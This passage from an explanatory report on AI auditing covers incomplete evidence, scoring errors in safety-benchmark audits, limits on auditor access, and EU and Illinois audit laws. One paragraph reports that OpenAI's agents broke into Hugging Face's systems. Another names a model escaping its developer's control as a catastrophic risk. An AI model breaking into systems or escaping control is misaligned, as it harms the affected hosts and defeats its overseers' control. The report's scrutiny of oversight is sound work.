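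Evidence can also be authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses. For 74 of them, the recording was exactly the maximum length the program allowed, so it may have been cut short. A digital signature on such a recording would be valid but wouldn't show that anything was missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what it leaves out.

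### Errors in audits

Honest and independent auditors can still make mistakes. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe several from their own work. They edited questions in five safety benchmarks to see whether the scores of two language models changed only when they should. Some of the results looked plausible but were wrong:

- Relabelling the answer options had no effect on two benchmarks, because the scoring program never received the new labels.
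- A program that extracted answers from one model's text could read only 44% of them. It marked the other 56% wrong.
- One model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotyping, which looked like excellent fairness. The answer key was reversed, so the model had in fact almost always preferred the stereotype.

The researchers introduced a second error while fixing the first. Their new program for scoring toxicity searched the 50 most probable tokens for two particular ones. It usually found neither and defaulted to the more common answer, so some edits appeared to have exactly zero effect. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

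This was a single project, so it doesn't show how often audits fail. It was also an audit of tests that score answers, so it is no reason to prefer output testing to inspecting the evidence. The researchers recommend publishing a history of the errors found in each audit and how much each error changed the results. Readers could then see whether anyone had checked the program behind a clean result.

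### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Their training data and model weights are trade secrets, and the data may contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can let outsiders infer a model's characteristics, extract text it was trained on or train an imitation. The hospital has a similar reason to limit access, since its tool logs contain patients' test results.

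These reasons support controlling how auditors see the evidence more than they support withholding it. An auditor can read documents on the developer's premises. The developer could run the auditor's searches of the training data and return only the matching passages, but the auditor would need a way to confirm that the searches covered the real data. Godinot and colleagues' method shows an auditor no more answers than an ordinary test of the same size would.

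But restrictions can leave an auditor with little to examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A few embedded evaluators may get deeper access than this, while a larger group of outside auditors would be more independent but see less.

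### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, though they have until August 2027 for models released before August 2025. Under the European Commission's template, developers list their main data sources, including the web domains that supplied the most text. This summary could help an auditor sort sources by how well they are vetted, as Alber and colleagues did with The Pile. But it only describes the evidence, so the public can't use it to search the training data for a false dose.

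The Act's rules for high-risk systems go further. Providers must manage the quality of training, validation and testing data, which must be as free of errors and as complete as possible. Market surveillance authorities can access these datasets when their work requires it. These rules cover some of the evidence behind a system's answers, but the data-governance duty doesn't explicitly cover the documents and tool outputs the system uses after release.

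The Act separately requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, though Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the logs needn't be tamper-evident. It also lets some providers assess their own compliance, while others need an outside body to do it.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) has postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, which include medical devices (National Law Review, 2026). If the hospital assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, its supplier has until 2 August 2028 to comply.

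Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with AI companies' support, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an annual audit of each developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the audit could score at most 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's first scale.

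These audits mainly concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Such incidents include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing these risks and followed it. The audit wouldn't normally cover a badly calibrated dose assistant.

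The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit provisions don't mention training data, retrieved documents or tool outputs. An auditor might obtain some of these if they are relevant to compliance, but the law guarantees only a review of documents and internal controls. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

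Suitable auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. The developer must publish each report within 30 days of receiving it but can redact trade secrets, and the copy it sends to the state may contain the same redactions. State officials may therefore be unable to check some of the auditor's conclusions against the evidence.
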